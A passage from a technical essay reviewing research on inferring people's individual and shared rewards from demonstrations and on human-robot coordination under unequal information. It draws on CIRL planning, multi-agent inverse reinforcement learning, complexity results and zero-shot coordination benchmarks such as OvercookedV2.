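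Knowing R is still not enough to find θ from a single task. If carrying two glasses at once earned 10 extra points of task reward, Ann would do it whether her liking for carrying them singly was worth 3 points or nothing. The learner needs tasks in which θ makes a difference. Even then, it can find θ only up to a constant, because adding the same amount in every state changes no decision. (The tasks in this model never end. In a job that does end, a bonus for every step would be a reason to dawdle.)

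Amin and colleagues first consider a learner that designs the tasks. In every state, the human can either stay there forever or move to a reference state worth 0. The human stays if θ + R is positive in the current state, so the learner can vary R and see when the human leaves. Suppose θ is 0.3 in some state, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With R = 0 the human stays, with R = −0.5 the human leaves, and with R = −0.25 the human stays. After these three demonstrations, the learner knows that θ is between 0.25 and 0.5. After ten, the range is about 0.002 wide.

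Each demonstration halves the range in every state at once, so the number needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of states. But each demonstration has to show what the human would do from every state, whereas watching someone work shows only what they do in the states they reach.

A household robot has to take the tasks as they come. In the second version, the robot proposes a policy for each new task, and the human gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of candidate values for θ and acts as if the center were correct. A mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a plane through the center, and the robot then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown values, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), and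 the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With ten unknown values and an ε of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065 mistakes in the worst case, when an adversary picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm facing such an adversary can be forced to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε). They extend the method to people who demonstrate one run through the task instead of a complete policy. The person then has to start from the state where the robot went wrong, since a fresh run might never reach it.

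This guarantee limits how often the robot surprises the human, but it does not ensure that the robot ever finds θ. If the same task comes up every day, the robot makes one mistake, copies the correction, and learns nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that the robot's estimate is within ε of θ once no possible task could cause another mistake, but the robot cannot ensure that it reaches that point while someone else chooses the tasks.

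Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, show that a reward learned from a single task can be wrong even when the imitator trained with it behaves correctly. They gave simulated robot arms a known reward for a job, such as closing a drawer, and a hidden "common-sense" reward for moving at a certain speed. The learner trained a neural network to represent the hidden reward while training an imitator to maximize the learned and known rewards together. With a single task, the imitator moved at the right speed, but the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. A new agent trained on the learned reward from scratch did not move at the right speed, even when doing the same job.

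Varying the target's position helped only within the same task. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed when the target was in a new position, but only 20% to 50% on a different task. When the demonstrations covered six tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88. On an unseen task, new agents averaged a speed of 0.69, against a desired speed of 0.8, and succeeded 99% of the time. Agents trained only on the task reward averaged 0.32. The hidden reward was about as simple as a reward can be and was unrelated to the task, so these results seem to be strong evidence against inferring preferences from a single task.

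All of these results depend on the designer specifying R correctly. An error that is the same in every task doesn't affect predictions of Ann's behaviour, because the learner compensates for it in θ and the total reward is still correct. For example, if the designer leaves out of R that glasses should be dry, the learner concludes that Ann likes them dry. But it would not expect the same of Ben, and an error that varied from task to task would make the estimate for Ann wrong too.

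### Many people with one task

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, reverse the arrangement. The task stays the same, nobody knows its reward, and the demonstrators differ in style, as tennis players do who all want to win. The total reward for style i is

R_i = R_task + α_i S_i

where S_i is the individual part and α_i is a weight that the designer sets. Neural networks represent R_task and each S_i.

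Their method, *Multi-Style Reward Distillation*, builds on *adversarial IRL*. For each style, a program learns to imitate the demonstrations while a classifier learns to tell the program's moves from the demonstrator's. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the demonstrator as

D_i = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + π_i)

where π_i is the probability that the program would make that move. To classify well, it has to find a reward that is high where the demonstrator goes and low where only the program goes. The program then trains on that reward, and the two steps alternate. The rewards are chosen to maximize the sum, over all styles, of

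E_demonstrator[log D_i] + E_program[log(1 − D_i)] − α_i E[‖S_i‖]

The two logarithms depend only on the totals, so moving f from one part to the other cannot change them. Only the last term, a penalty on the size of the individual part, can affect which split is chosen.

In the dishwasher example, with every α_i equal to 1, explanation A has a total penalty of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 and explanation B has a penalty of 1. No other split has a lower penalty than B, because the task reward that minimises the penalty for each option is the median of the three totals. (If the penalty grew with the square of S_i, the minimising task reward would be the mean, which is 11.7 for carrying glasses singly and still above 10.) The method would therefore choose B even if A were true, and the careful robot would carry its glasses one by one unnecessarily.

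Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that demonstrators put the task first and so do nearly as well at it as possible. But explanation A also meets that assumption, since carrying glasses one at a time earns 9 of a possible 10 points. The penalty gives the correct explanation only if people's preferences also roughly cancel out in every situation. More demonstrators help if that holds, but otherwise adding more people who are afraid of breaking glasses only reinforces the error. I would therefore call it a convention, and often a sensible one, to count whatever everybody does as part of the task.

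In the simulations, the preferences probably did cancel out. Chen and colleagues produced their demonstrators by training programs on the true task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, some of the 20 resulting styles leaned left of upright and others leaned right. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for ordinary adversarial IRL, which fitted one reward to all the demonstrators. In the other task, a one-legged robot moved forward in only two styles, hopping and crawling, and the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

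The individual rewards were harder to recover. For the pole, their average correlation with the true preferences was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for adversarial IRL when it learned each style separately. Chen and colleagues report that this difference is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043), but it would not be significant in a two-tailed test.

They also asked ten students to guide a robot arm by hand through three table tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls. The true rewards are unknown, so Chen and colleagues compared recordings of successful returns with copies edited to make the ball miss. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for the successes and 1.28 for the edited misses. It therefore includes something about returning the ball, but this test cannot show whether it also includes habits that all ten students shared. The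 students used the strokes they had been told to use, so the styles were not really preferences, and the algorithm was given the stroke type for each recording.

Chen and colleagues count behavior that people share as part of the task, while Glazer and colleagues count behavior that recurs across tasks as common sense. The first method could therefore include careful handling of glasses in the task reward, while the second could exclude it.

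### The same people in different groups

When people work together, an observer may also mistake concern for a partner for a personal taste, as with the human who takes a glass only to spare the robot. Villin and Dimitrakakis try to separate the two by watching the same agents in different groups. In their altruism model, agent i in a group of n maximizes

R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ r_k(s, a_k)

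where the sum runs over the other members of the group. The observer knows neither the agent's own *intrinsic reward* r_i nor its altruism level λ_i.

Suppose one glass and one plate are left. Ann picks first, and her partner takes the other item. Ben gets 2 more points from a plate than from a glass, and Cara gets 2 more from a glass. With a β of 1, all three of these explanations predict that Ann takes the glass 88% of the time when she works with Ben:

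| Explanation | Takes the glass with Ben | Takes the glass with Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Ann likes the glass better by 2 points and is selfish (λ = 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Ann has no preference and values her partner's reward as her own (λ = 1) | 88% | 12% |
| Ann likes the glass better by 4 points and is spiteful (λ = −1) | 88% | 99.8% |

Watching Ann work with Cara for a few days would settle the matter, because Cara's tastes differ from Ben's. Even years of watching Ann with Ben, or with a new partner who shared his tastes, would not settle it. Ann's altruism shows here only because her choice determines what is left for her partner. If both picked at the same moment and the job then ended, Ann could not affect her partner's intrinsic reward, so λ would not affect her behavior.

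The real problem is harder because the observer doesn't know the partners' intrinsic rewards either, and because rewards that cancel out over time don't show in behaviour. Suppose Ann gets a point whenever the cupboard opens and loses it when the cupboard closes. Apart from an adjustment for discounting, her total doesn't change, so she behaves as before. Such additions are known as *potential-based shaping*, and IRL can't detect them with a single agent either. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing one group leaves this ambiguity in every agent's intrinsic reward, even if the observer knows all the altruism levels.

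In a team, however, the size of the repayment depends on what the others are likely to do with the cupboard. An addition that cancels out when Ann works with Ben affects her behaviour when she works with Cara, provided that Ben and Cara behave differently enough. The *rank condition* defines how different they must be. Let T_a be the table of probabilities of moving between states when Ann takes action a and the rest of the group behave as usual. For every action, write I − γT_a for one group beside I − γT_a for the other, where I is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all the actions. With |S| states, the stack has 2|S| columns, and its rank must be 2|S| − 1. The rank can't be higher, because a constant added to all of Ann's values in one group and subtracted in the other always cancels out, and the condition requires that nothing else does.

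The main theorem concerns a pool with one more agent than a group can hold. If every agent appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, the observer can determine all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. The observer would need the same number of groups even if the altruism levels were already known.

The theorem also seems to need the partners' expected rewards to vary from state to state, which the proof takes for granted. If Ben and Cara don't care what happens, Ann's concern for them doesn't affect what she does, so no grouping would reveal it, even if the rank condition held because Ben helped Ann and Cara got in her way. The theorem assumes that the observer knows β and that the agents are in equilibrium, each choosing Boltzmann-rationally given what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe this equilibrium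 as unique for given rewards, which is true only if the choices are noisy enough. In the earlier game with the cutlery and the pans, own composites and a β of 1 give one equilibrium near each split. The theorem probably still holds, because it starts from the equilibrium that the observer saw.

The theorem also doesn't solve the original problem of separating task reward from individual reward. The model has no separate task reward, so if Ann, Ben and Cara all want the dishwasher empty, that wish is part of each person's intrinsic reward. The observer can recover each intrinsic reward and still not know how much of it comes from the shared task.

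### Tests with simulated groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two ways of inferring the rewards. The direct method computes the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well that equilibrium predicts the demonstrations. The policy-first method estimates how each agent behaves in each group, then searches for rewards under which no agent's behavior is far from a Boltzmann-rational response to the others. The policy-first method doesn't require computing equilibria or assuming that the agents have reached one exactly. It took about six minutes, compared with an hour and 43 minutes for the direct method.

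They compared both with an adversarial method for several agents and with the method of Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, which learns one reward per agent from the long-term value of each action, averaged over what the other agents do. The test used random three-player games with 512 states and a pool of four agents, whose altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. An error of 1 is what random guessing would give on average:

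| Method | Altruism error with four groups | Altruism error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Haynam and colleagues | not tested | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Every method used the same number of demonstrations, so the policy-first method's gain came from the variety of groups rather than more data. The two older methods used demonstrations from only one group, so 0.352 is the fair figure to compare them with.

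The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four, which is evidence against the view that several groups are essential. Its assumptions may have excluded many of the alternatives, since it required all intrinsic rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and started from a prior that favored some values over others. It was less reliable in four-player games, where it got worse with more data. The policy-first method also depended on its prior. With a nearly uniform prior, its estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guessing, even with demonstrations from several groups. Observing different groups reduces the ambiguity, but when demonstrations are limited, the observer still needs a reasonable prior over the rewards.

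A second test shows what can happen if the observer confuses the parts of an agent's reward. Three simulated cooks work in pairs. One earns a point for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All are selfish or mildly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After learning from their behavior, an AI replaces one cook and maximizes that cook's estimated intrinsic reward plus a chosen multiple of the partner's. A higher multiple should make the AI more helpful.

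With the policy-first method and all three pairs, the AI helped its partner almost as much as an AI that knew the true rewards. This held at every level of altruism, although the AI had never seen an altruistic cook. With rewards from the method of Haynam and colleagues, raising the AI's altruism did not help the partner and sometimes did harm. A cook who blocks the pot out of spite looks much like one who enjoys standing there. An altruistic AI that infers enjoyment will make room for its partner at the pot, whether or not the partner wants to be there.

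The policy-first method had similar trouble when it had data from only one pair. Its altruism error was 0.076, but its error for the intrinsic rewards was 0.225, compared with 0.016 with three pairs. The partner's results were also about 13 times further from what they should have been. An AI can therefore estimate well how spiteful people are and still fail to help them, because helping requires knowing what they want.

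These tests were simulations in which every agent knew the others' intrinsic rewards, as familiar colleagues might. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) drop this assumption in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*. In their model, each team member has a list of possible reward profiles for its teammate and updates how likely it thinks each one is, much as the Bayesian Learner does. The observer reconstructs these beliefs, then infers each member's reward given what that member believed at each step.

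In a simulated search-and-rescue task, Wu and colleagues recovered rewards similar to the true ones when the list contained profiles close to the truth. When it included profiles with the opposite goals, the inference failed to converge. The observer therefore needs a fair idea of the true rewards beforehand, which is hard to have with strangers, the case the method was meant for.

### Rewards that only have to fit

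*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) describes the full set of rewards consistent with given demonstrations. In Markov games where the agents' interests are partly aligned, this set contains many different rewards unless the observer makes further assumptions. The methods above are compatible with this result because each adds a known task reward, a penalty on individual parts, or a fixed formula for altruism together with several groups.

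Without such additions, behavior leaves much of an agent's reward undetermined. In Haynam and colleagues' method, an agent's behavior constrains its reward only on average over the other agents' actions. If two agents have five actions each, one agent's reward has 25 unknown values in each state, one for each pair of actions, but its behavior provides only five constraints. The method has to choose among the rewards that satisfy these constraints by using a general preference for small or simple rewards.

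In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out when observed behaviour determines a unique set of payoffs in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, a single round yields m + n − 2 equations. With four actions each, that is 6 equations for 16 unknown payoffs. They therefore assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that the weights are unique exactly when the number of independent equations equals the number of weights.

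Their games have no shared task, but the same count applies to a team with a common composite, since both players' choices depend on one table of payoffs. The cutlery-and-pans game has three weights: 4 for splitting the work, 2 for the human taking the cutlery and 1 for the robot taking it. Each player has two actions, so an observer gets only two equations, too few to find all three weights. An observer who already knows the robot's reward can find the other two weights, unless the human takes the cutlery exactly half the time. If the same feature appeared in both the task reward and an individual reward, no number of equations would help, because f could move between its two weights.

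These calculations also require β. A person who takes the glass 88% of the time may gain 2 points from it and have a β of 1, or gain 4 points and have a β of 0.5. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) prove that in the same kind of competitive game, an observer cannot separate the size of the rewards from the players' rationality without fixing a scale. They set the scale by fixing the length of the weight vector. If the chosen length is wrong, the estimate of rationality is wrong too, but the weights stay in the right proportions.

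Knowing the relative sizes of one person's rewards is enough to predict that person's choices, but adding several people's rewards together requires a common scale. A known task reward can provide one. If an observer sees how many points of task reward it takes to make Ann put up with two glasses at once, the observer has measured her dislike in task points.

Some researchers no longer try to find the true reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, cite Freihaut and Ramponi and aim for "reward compatibility rather than reward identification". Their method learns a shared set of reward features and a separate list of weights for each agent. The learned rewards only have to score the demonstrated actions higher than the alternatives, given what each agent could expect from the others. The method works from fixed recordings and doesn't need a simulator, so it suits the study of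 animals.

A method can succeed at reproducing expert behavior even when the rewards it learns are inaccurate. In one simulated game, two agents collect gems of their own color for 1 point each or a purple gem together for 6. In the version with continuous movement, programs that imitated the experts earned 3.98 points on average, compared with the experts' 3.34, although the learned rewards had a correlation of only about 0.65 with the true ones.

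Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to recordings of five pairs of mice. Each pair received a reward only when both mice went to the same zone, and in each pair one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on where they were in the arena, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner (p = 0.026 for the difference at close range). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the follower is motivated to stay near the leader.

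A mouse that stays close to the leader may do so because it likes company, which would be an individual reward. It may also be following the task reward, since staying close to the leader is a good way to end up in the right zone. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well. Observing the same mouse in a task that rewards the pair for keeping apart would help distinguish between the two explanations.

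## Coordination when agents know different parts of the reward

A member of a team has to act while still unsure what the others want, whereas someone watching mice can take as long as they like to reach a conclusion. Coordination can fail even if all members have the same payoff.

One cause is that actions both earn reward and convey information, and the action that earns the most reward may not convey the most information. This happens in the paperclip game when the human is nearly indifferent.

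Another cause is that several joint policies may be equally good. Suppose neither agent prefers cutlery to pans, so either way of splitting the work earns 4 and a collision earns 0. Two agents who see everything and calculate perfectly will still collide half the time if each picks one of the two splits at random.

An optimal policy pair settles both matters in advance. How hard it is to find depends on who knows what.

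### One-sided ignorance

In a CIRL game, only the human has private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent. They build on a general method that *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) describes, which introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see:

1. The coordinator knows the current state and all past actions, but not θ. It holds a belief about θ.
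2. It gives the robot an action, and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ.
3. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator sees this action, rules out or downgrades the values of θ that do not fit it, and issues new instructions.

The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For example, 1,000 arrangements of items in a dishwasher and six possible preferences give 6,000 hidden states. For any policy pair in the original game, some coordinator policy earns the same expected reward.

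The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can compute the same belief. If two histories lead to the same state and belief, every plan has the same expected reward after either of them, so the players gain nothing by remembering which happened. The robot therefore needs only the current state and its belief, and the human needs only these and θ.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out, however, that updating the belief requires knowing the human's entire policy. The coordinator knows that policy because it issued the rule, but a robot that has no prior agreement with its partner has to guess it.

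The general problem is much harder. In a *decentralized POMDP* (Dec-POMDP), the agents share a reward, but each keeps receiving private observations. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that in such problems, generally no single estimate can replace an agent's history. The coordinator's hidden state must then include everything each agent has seen. If each agent privately sees one of two signals at every step, it has over a million possible histories after 20 steps, and two agents together have over a trillion.

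*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that finite Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. NEXP covers problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check. No algorithm can therefore solve all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. By comparison, ordinary POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and exact methods solve them in exponential time.

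The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on a grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules. For instance, tiles on neighboring squares have to match, and if both agents see the same square, they must name the same tile. To be sure of never losing a point, both agents must have memorized the same valid tiling of the whole grid, which has exponentially more squares than the puzzle's description has symbols.

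CIRL avoids this because the human learns θ at the start and neither player receives private information afterward. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is also easier (NP-complete) if the agents together see the whole state and neither affects what happens to the other or what the other sees. Robots that share a kitchen rarely meet that condition.

### The 2018 Bellman update

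The reduction keeps the hidden state small but gives the coordinator a very large number of options. Its rule for the human must specify an action for every θ, so at each step it chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| instructions. In a cooking game with two ingredients, where each player can add either ingredient or nothing, there are 27 instructions if there are two possible recipes and 2,187 if there are six.

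Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the exponential factor. They start from a plan for the robot, σ, which consists of an action a_R to take now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. The human knows θ and sees the state, so the planner can work out which action such a human would choose in response. The value of the plan is then

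V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_v(a_H)(s′, θ)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. A *Bellman update* is a step of this kind, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow. Once the robot's plan is fixed, a human who wants soup can choose without considering what a human who wants a sandwich would do. The planner can therefore find the best action for each θ separately and never has to list the combinations. Only the |A_R| robot actions remain to choose from at each step, and the result is still optimal.

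Malik and colleagues timed both versions on the cooking game with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Adding ingredients still slows the new method more than adding recipes does, because the robot needs a follow-up plan for every human action. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the update into approximate methods, one of which handled a game with about 10^10 states.

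The update can also account for human error. If it averages over the human's likely actions instead of taking the maximum, the robot can plan for any human whose choice probabilities depend on the values of the actions, including a Boltzmann-rational human.

A faster planner does not ensure that the human will follow their part of the plan. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught as the plan prescribed, even if the human made mistakes. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70% if the human was rational and about 40% if not.

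### Two-sided ignorance

The human in a CIRL game knows the whole reward, and in Zhao and colleagues' game the human also knows the robot's individual reward. Suppose instead that each agent knows its own individual reward but not the other's. Two items remain, a basket of cutlery and a rack of pans, and both agents maximize the same composite reward. They earn a task reward of 4 if they choose different items and 0 if they collide by choosing the same one. An agent who likes handling cutlery gets 2 points for it, and one who doesn't gets 0. Each agent likes it with probability one half, independently of the other, and they choose simultaneously.

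| Who likes the cutlery | Best possible | Each takes it if they like it | The human always takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 4 (both grab) | 6 |
| Only the human | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the robot | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 (both yield) | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |

When both agents follow the rule of taking the cutlery only if they like it, neither can gain by abandoning the rule alone. But they do worse than if they ignored preferences and always gave the cutlery to the human. No pair of rules averages more than 5.

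If the human knew the robot's preference, the pair could average 5.5. The robot would take the cutlery whenever it liked it, and the human would predict this and take whatever was left. The pair therefore loses nothing when only the robot is ignorant of the other's preference, but loses half a point per load when both are. A robot that could announce its preference beforehand would recover that half point. The dark temperature display that Emmons and colleagues discuss substitutes for this announcement when the robot cannot speak.

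Always giving the cutlery to the robot also averages 5, so the agents still need to agree on a convention. If each follows the convention that gives it the cutlery, both grab the cutlery and average 2. If each follows the one that gives the other agent the cutlery, both take the pans and get nothing.

If there are more loads to come, the agents could use the first to learn each other's preferences, with each taking the cutlery only if they liked it. After that, the pair could average 5.5 points per load, though they would still need to agree on who takes the cutlery when their preferences match. This approach lowers the score for the first load by 1 point and raises it by half a point for each later one, so it increases the total if there are at least four loads.

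Coordination gets worse when an agent learns something privately. Suppose the convention gives the cutlery to the human, who does not care for it. The human then reads the robot's manual and learns that the robot likes cutlery. Swapping would raise the total from 4 to 6. But if the robot does not know that the human has read the manual, it takes the pans as usual, and if the human leaves it the cutlery, the total falls to 0. Now suppose the robot has noticed the human reading, but the human does not know this and keeps to the convention. If the robot expects a swap, both take the cutlery and the total is 2. Besides knowing what the other wants, each agent here must know what the other knows, and whether the other knows that they know it.

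The coordinator can end this regress as long as the two individual rewards are the only private information. It gives each agent a rule that maps that agent's individual reward to an action. Both agents compute the same joint belief from what both have seen, and each then applies its rule to its own reward. The number of hidden states grows to |S| × |Θ_H| × |Θ_R|, but it does not increase with every step. The 2018 update no longer applies directly, because the human cannot see the robot's individual reward and the coordinator must also choose a complete rule for the robot.

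The manual does not fit this scheme because it is private evidence that arrives during the task. In *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019), the coordinator keeps a belief over every agent's private memory as well as the state of the world. This is correct, but it brings back the growing set of histories that makes the general problem hard.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyzes a shared-reward game in which only the human knows the reward and only the machine knows how good its proposed action is. The team loses reward when the human relies on prior beliefs instead of updating them based on the machine's move.

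Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, study a practical case of both agents grabbing the same thing. A human and a robot remove blemished onions from a conveyor, and neither can be sure whether the other has judged an onion to be blemished, so both may reach for it. Earlier methods for learning a team's reward assumed that every agent sees the whole state. Dec-AIRL uses recordings of two people at work to learn a common reward and a separate policy for each worker, based only on what that worker can see. When the workers cannot affect each other, the model allows the common reward to split into one part per worker. A robot that used one worker's learned policy avoided clashes much better than robots trained with two earlier methods.

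### Learning to coordinate without an agreement

A new household robot and its owner have no agreed policy to start from. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, where only the human sees each round's preference and both players receive the same reward between 0 and 1, the *α-assistance regret* measures how well such a pair learns one over T rounds. It is

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward earned)

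where the best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most over all T rounds. With α = 1, the regret is the pair's whole shortfall. The 63% guarantee mentioned earlier corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e and a regret that grows more slowly than T.

The number comes from a covering problem. Suppose the human has k actions that earn no reward and serve only as signals. The assistant attaches one reply to each signal, and the pair wants these k replies to satisfy as many preferences as possible. A simple method adds one reply at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most unmet preferences. This achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, and guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

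Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this limit to learning. They show that an efficient learner with an α above 1 − 1/e could solve the covering problem by playing the corresponding assistance game. So unless RP = NP, no algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can keep the regret for such an α polynomial in the size of the game and growing no faster than T^(1 − c) for a fixed c > 0. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with errors in only one direction. The result concerns the hardest games, so an ordinary kitchen may be much easier.

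If the players have no prior agreement, the algorithms' regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they start with a shared code, regret grows as T^(1/2), and four times as many rounds are enough. No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors, and it is an open question whether a pair can reach that rate without a shared code.

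The code saves time because the human can spell out a new plan in a short string of actions, and the assistant does not have to find out by trial and error which replies now work.

The repeated model leaves out much of what makes a household task difficult. Only what the players have learned carries over between rounds, so a glass broken in one round does not affect the next.

Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this restriction is necessary. In a game with three preferences and two signals, an opponent who picked each preference after seeing the previous rounds could make the pair lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they practiced. Real people probably fall between these two cases, since their tastes may shift because of what a robot keeps serving them.

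### Assistance at scale

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid choosing among joint policies by holding the human's policy fixed. Their building assistant learns a best response to a model of human players, so it doesn't need to agree on a joint policy with the human, but its success depends on how well the model matches real people.

The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. There are too many possible houses for the assistant to assign a probability to each one, so its neural network estimates the probability of each of the ten possible contents for every cell, which takes only 11,000 numbers. This works well here because the reward counts each block separately, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that cell. A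 goal such as "the two towers must match" could not be scored one cell at a time.

Besides predicting the human's moves, the network suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. Each simulation in the search picks a promising assistant action, samples a human response, adds the expected reward and continues. After many simulations, the search favors the actions it has tried most often. The network then trains on the search's choices and on what actually happened. The finished assistant did as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

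Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, some of them trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Real players built 42% of a house in five minutes. Simulated humans trained to maximize reward built 96% or 97%, even though one of them approximated Boltzmann rationality. They also predicted real actions poorly. The best pure imitators built only 18%, probably because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with search built 44%. Combined models also produced the best assistants overall, while the reward-maximizing models produced the worst.

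With the combined model as its partner, the assistant reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict human actions reduced them only to 240, and further training on recordings of an expert assistant did not help (241).

In the study with real players, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the one trained on expert recordings 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the gap to the expert is still sizable. Only the assistant lacked information about the reward. Participants could see the plan of the house as a transparent overlay, and the assistant had no private costs for them to learn about.

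### Unequal information between strangers

*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner without having trained together. Researchers often test it by training several agents separately and then pairing them. The *self-play* score is the reward an agent gets with its training partner, and the *cross-play* score is the reward it gets with an agent it has not trained with.

Overcooked, the cooking game in which Yu and colleagues tested invented preferences, was a popular test of this kind. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that it mostly measures how well agents handle unfamiliar situations. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. After they trained again with their own partners, but from starting positions taken from games between different agents, they scored 184 and 140. Most of the failures had therefore come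 from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unusual counter, rather than incompatible conventions. Both players could also see the whole kitchen, so neither had anything to tell the other.

OvercookedV2 limits how far each player can see and lets only one of them read the display that shows a randomly chosen recipe. In some of its new kitchens, the informed player can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other player, but pressing it reduces the reward. In others, the players learn only whether a delivery was correct, so players who haven't played together before have to work out a way to signal the recipe as they play. In the rest, the uninformed player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the partner puts in the pot.

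The table gives the average scores in the simpler version of each kitchen. Negative scores are possible because wrong deliveries can lose points.

| How the recipe can become known | Self-play training, usual partner | Self-play training, stranger | Varied starting positions, stranger | Other-play, stranger | Fictitious co-play, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
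| Delivery feedback | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Partner's ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

*Other-play* swaps recipe ingredients during training so that partners cannot rely on arbitrary codes. *Fictitious co-play* trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Agents trained with either method scored far below self-play agents paired with their usual partners.

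Recordings of the games show why. Self-play agents avoided the button's penalty by inventing signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Strangers who did not know the signal stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The same thing happened in the paperclip game when only the robot knew the reversed code.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that experience with more situations is not enough for these kitchens. The results clearly support this for the first two kinds. But in the simple kitchen with only ingredients to watch, varied starting positions raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The players can already infer much about the recipe from an ingredient in the pot, so they need a convention less.

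The kitchens with delivery feedback require the kind of learning that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, in which an assistant tries replies and remembers which ones worked. But their guarantees apply to long runs of play, and a single cooking session leaves little time for trial and error. In the kitchen where only ingredients carry information, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead lets agents share what they are paying attention to, but only within the receiver's field of view, so that the recipe stays private.

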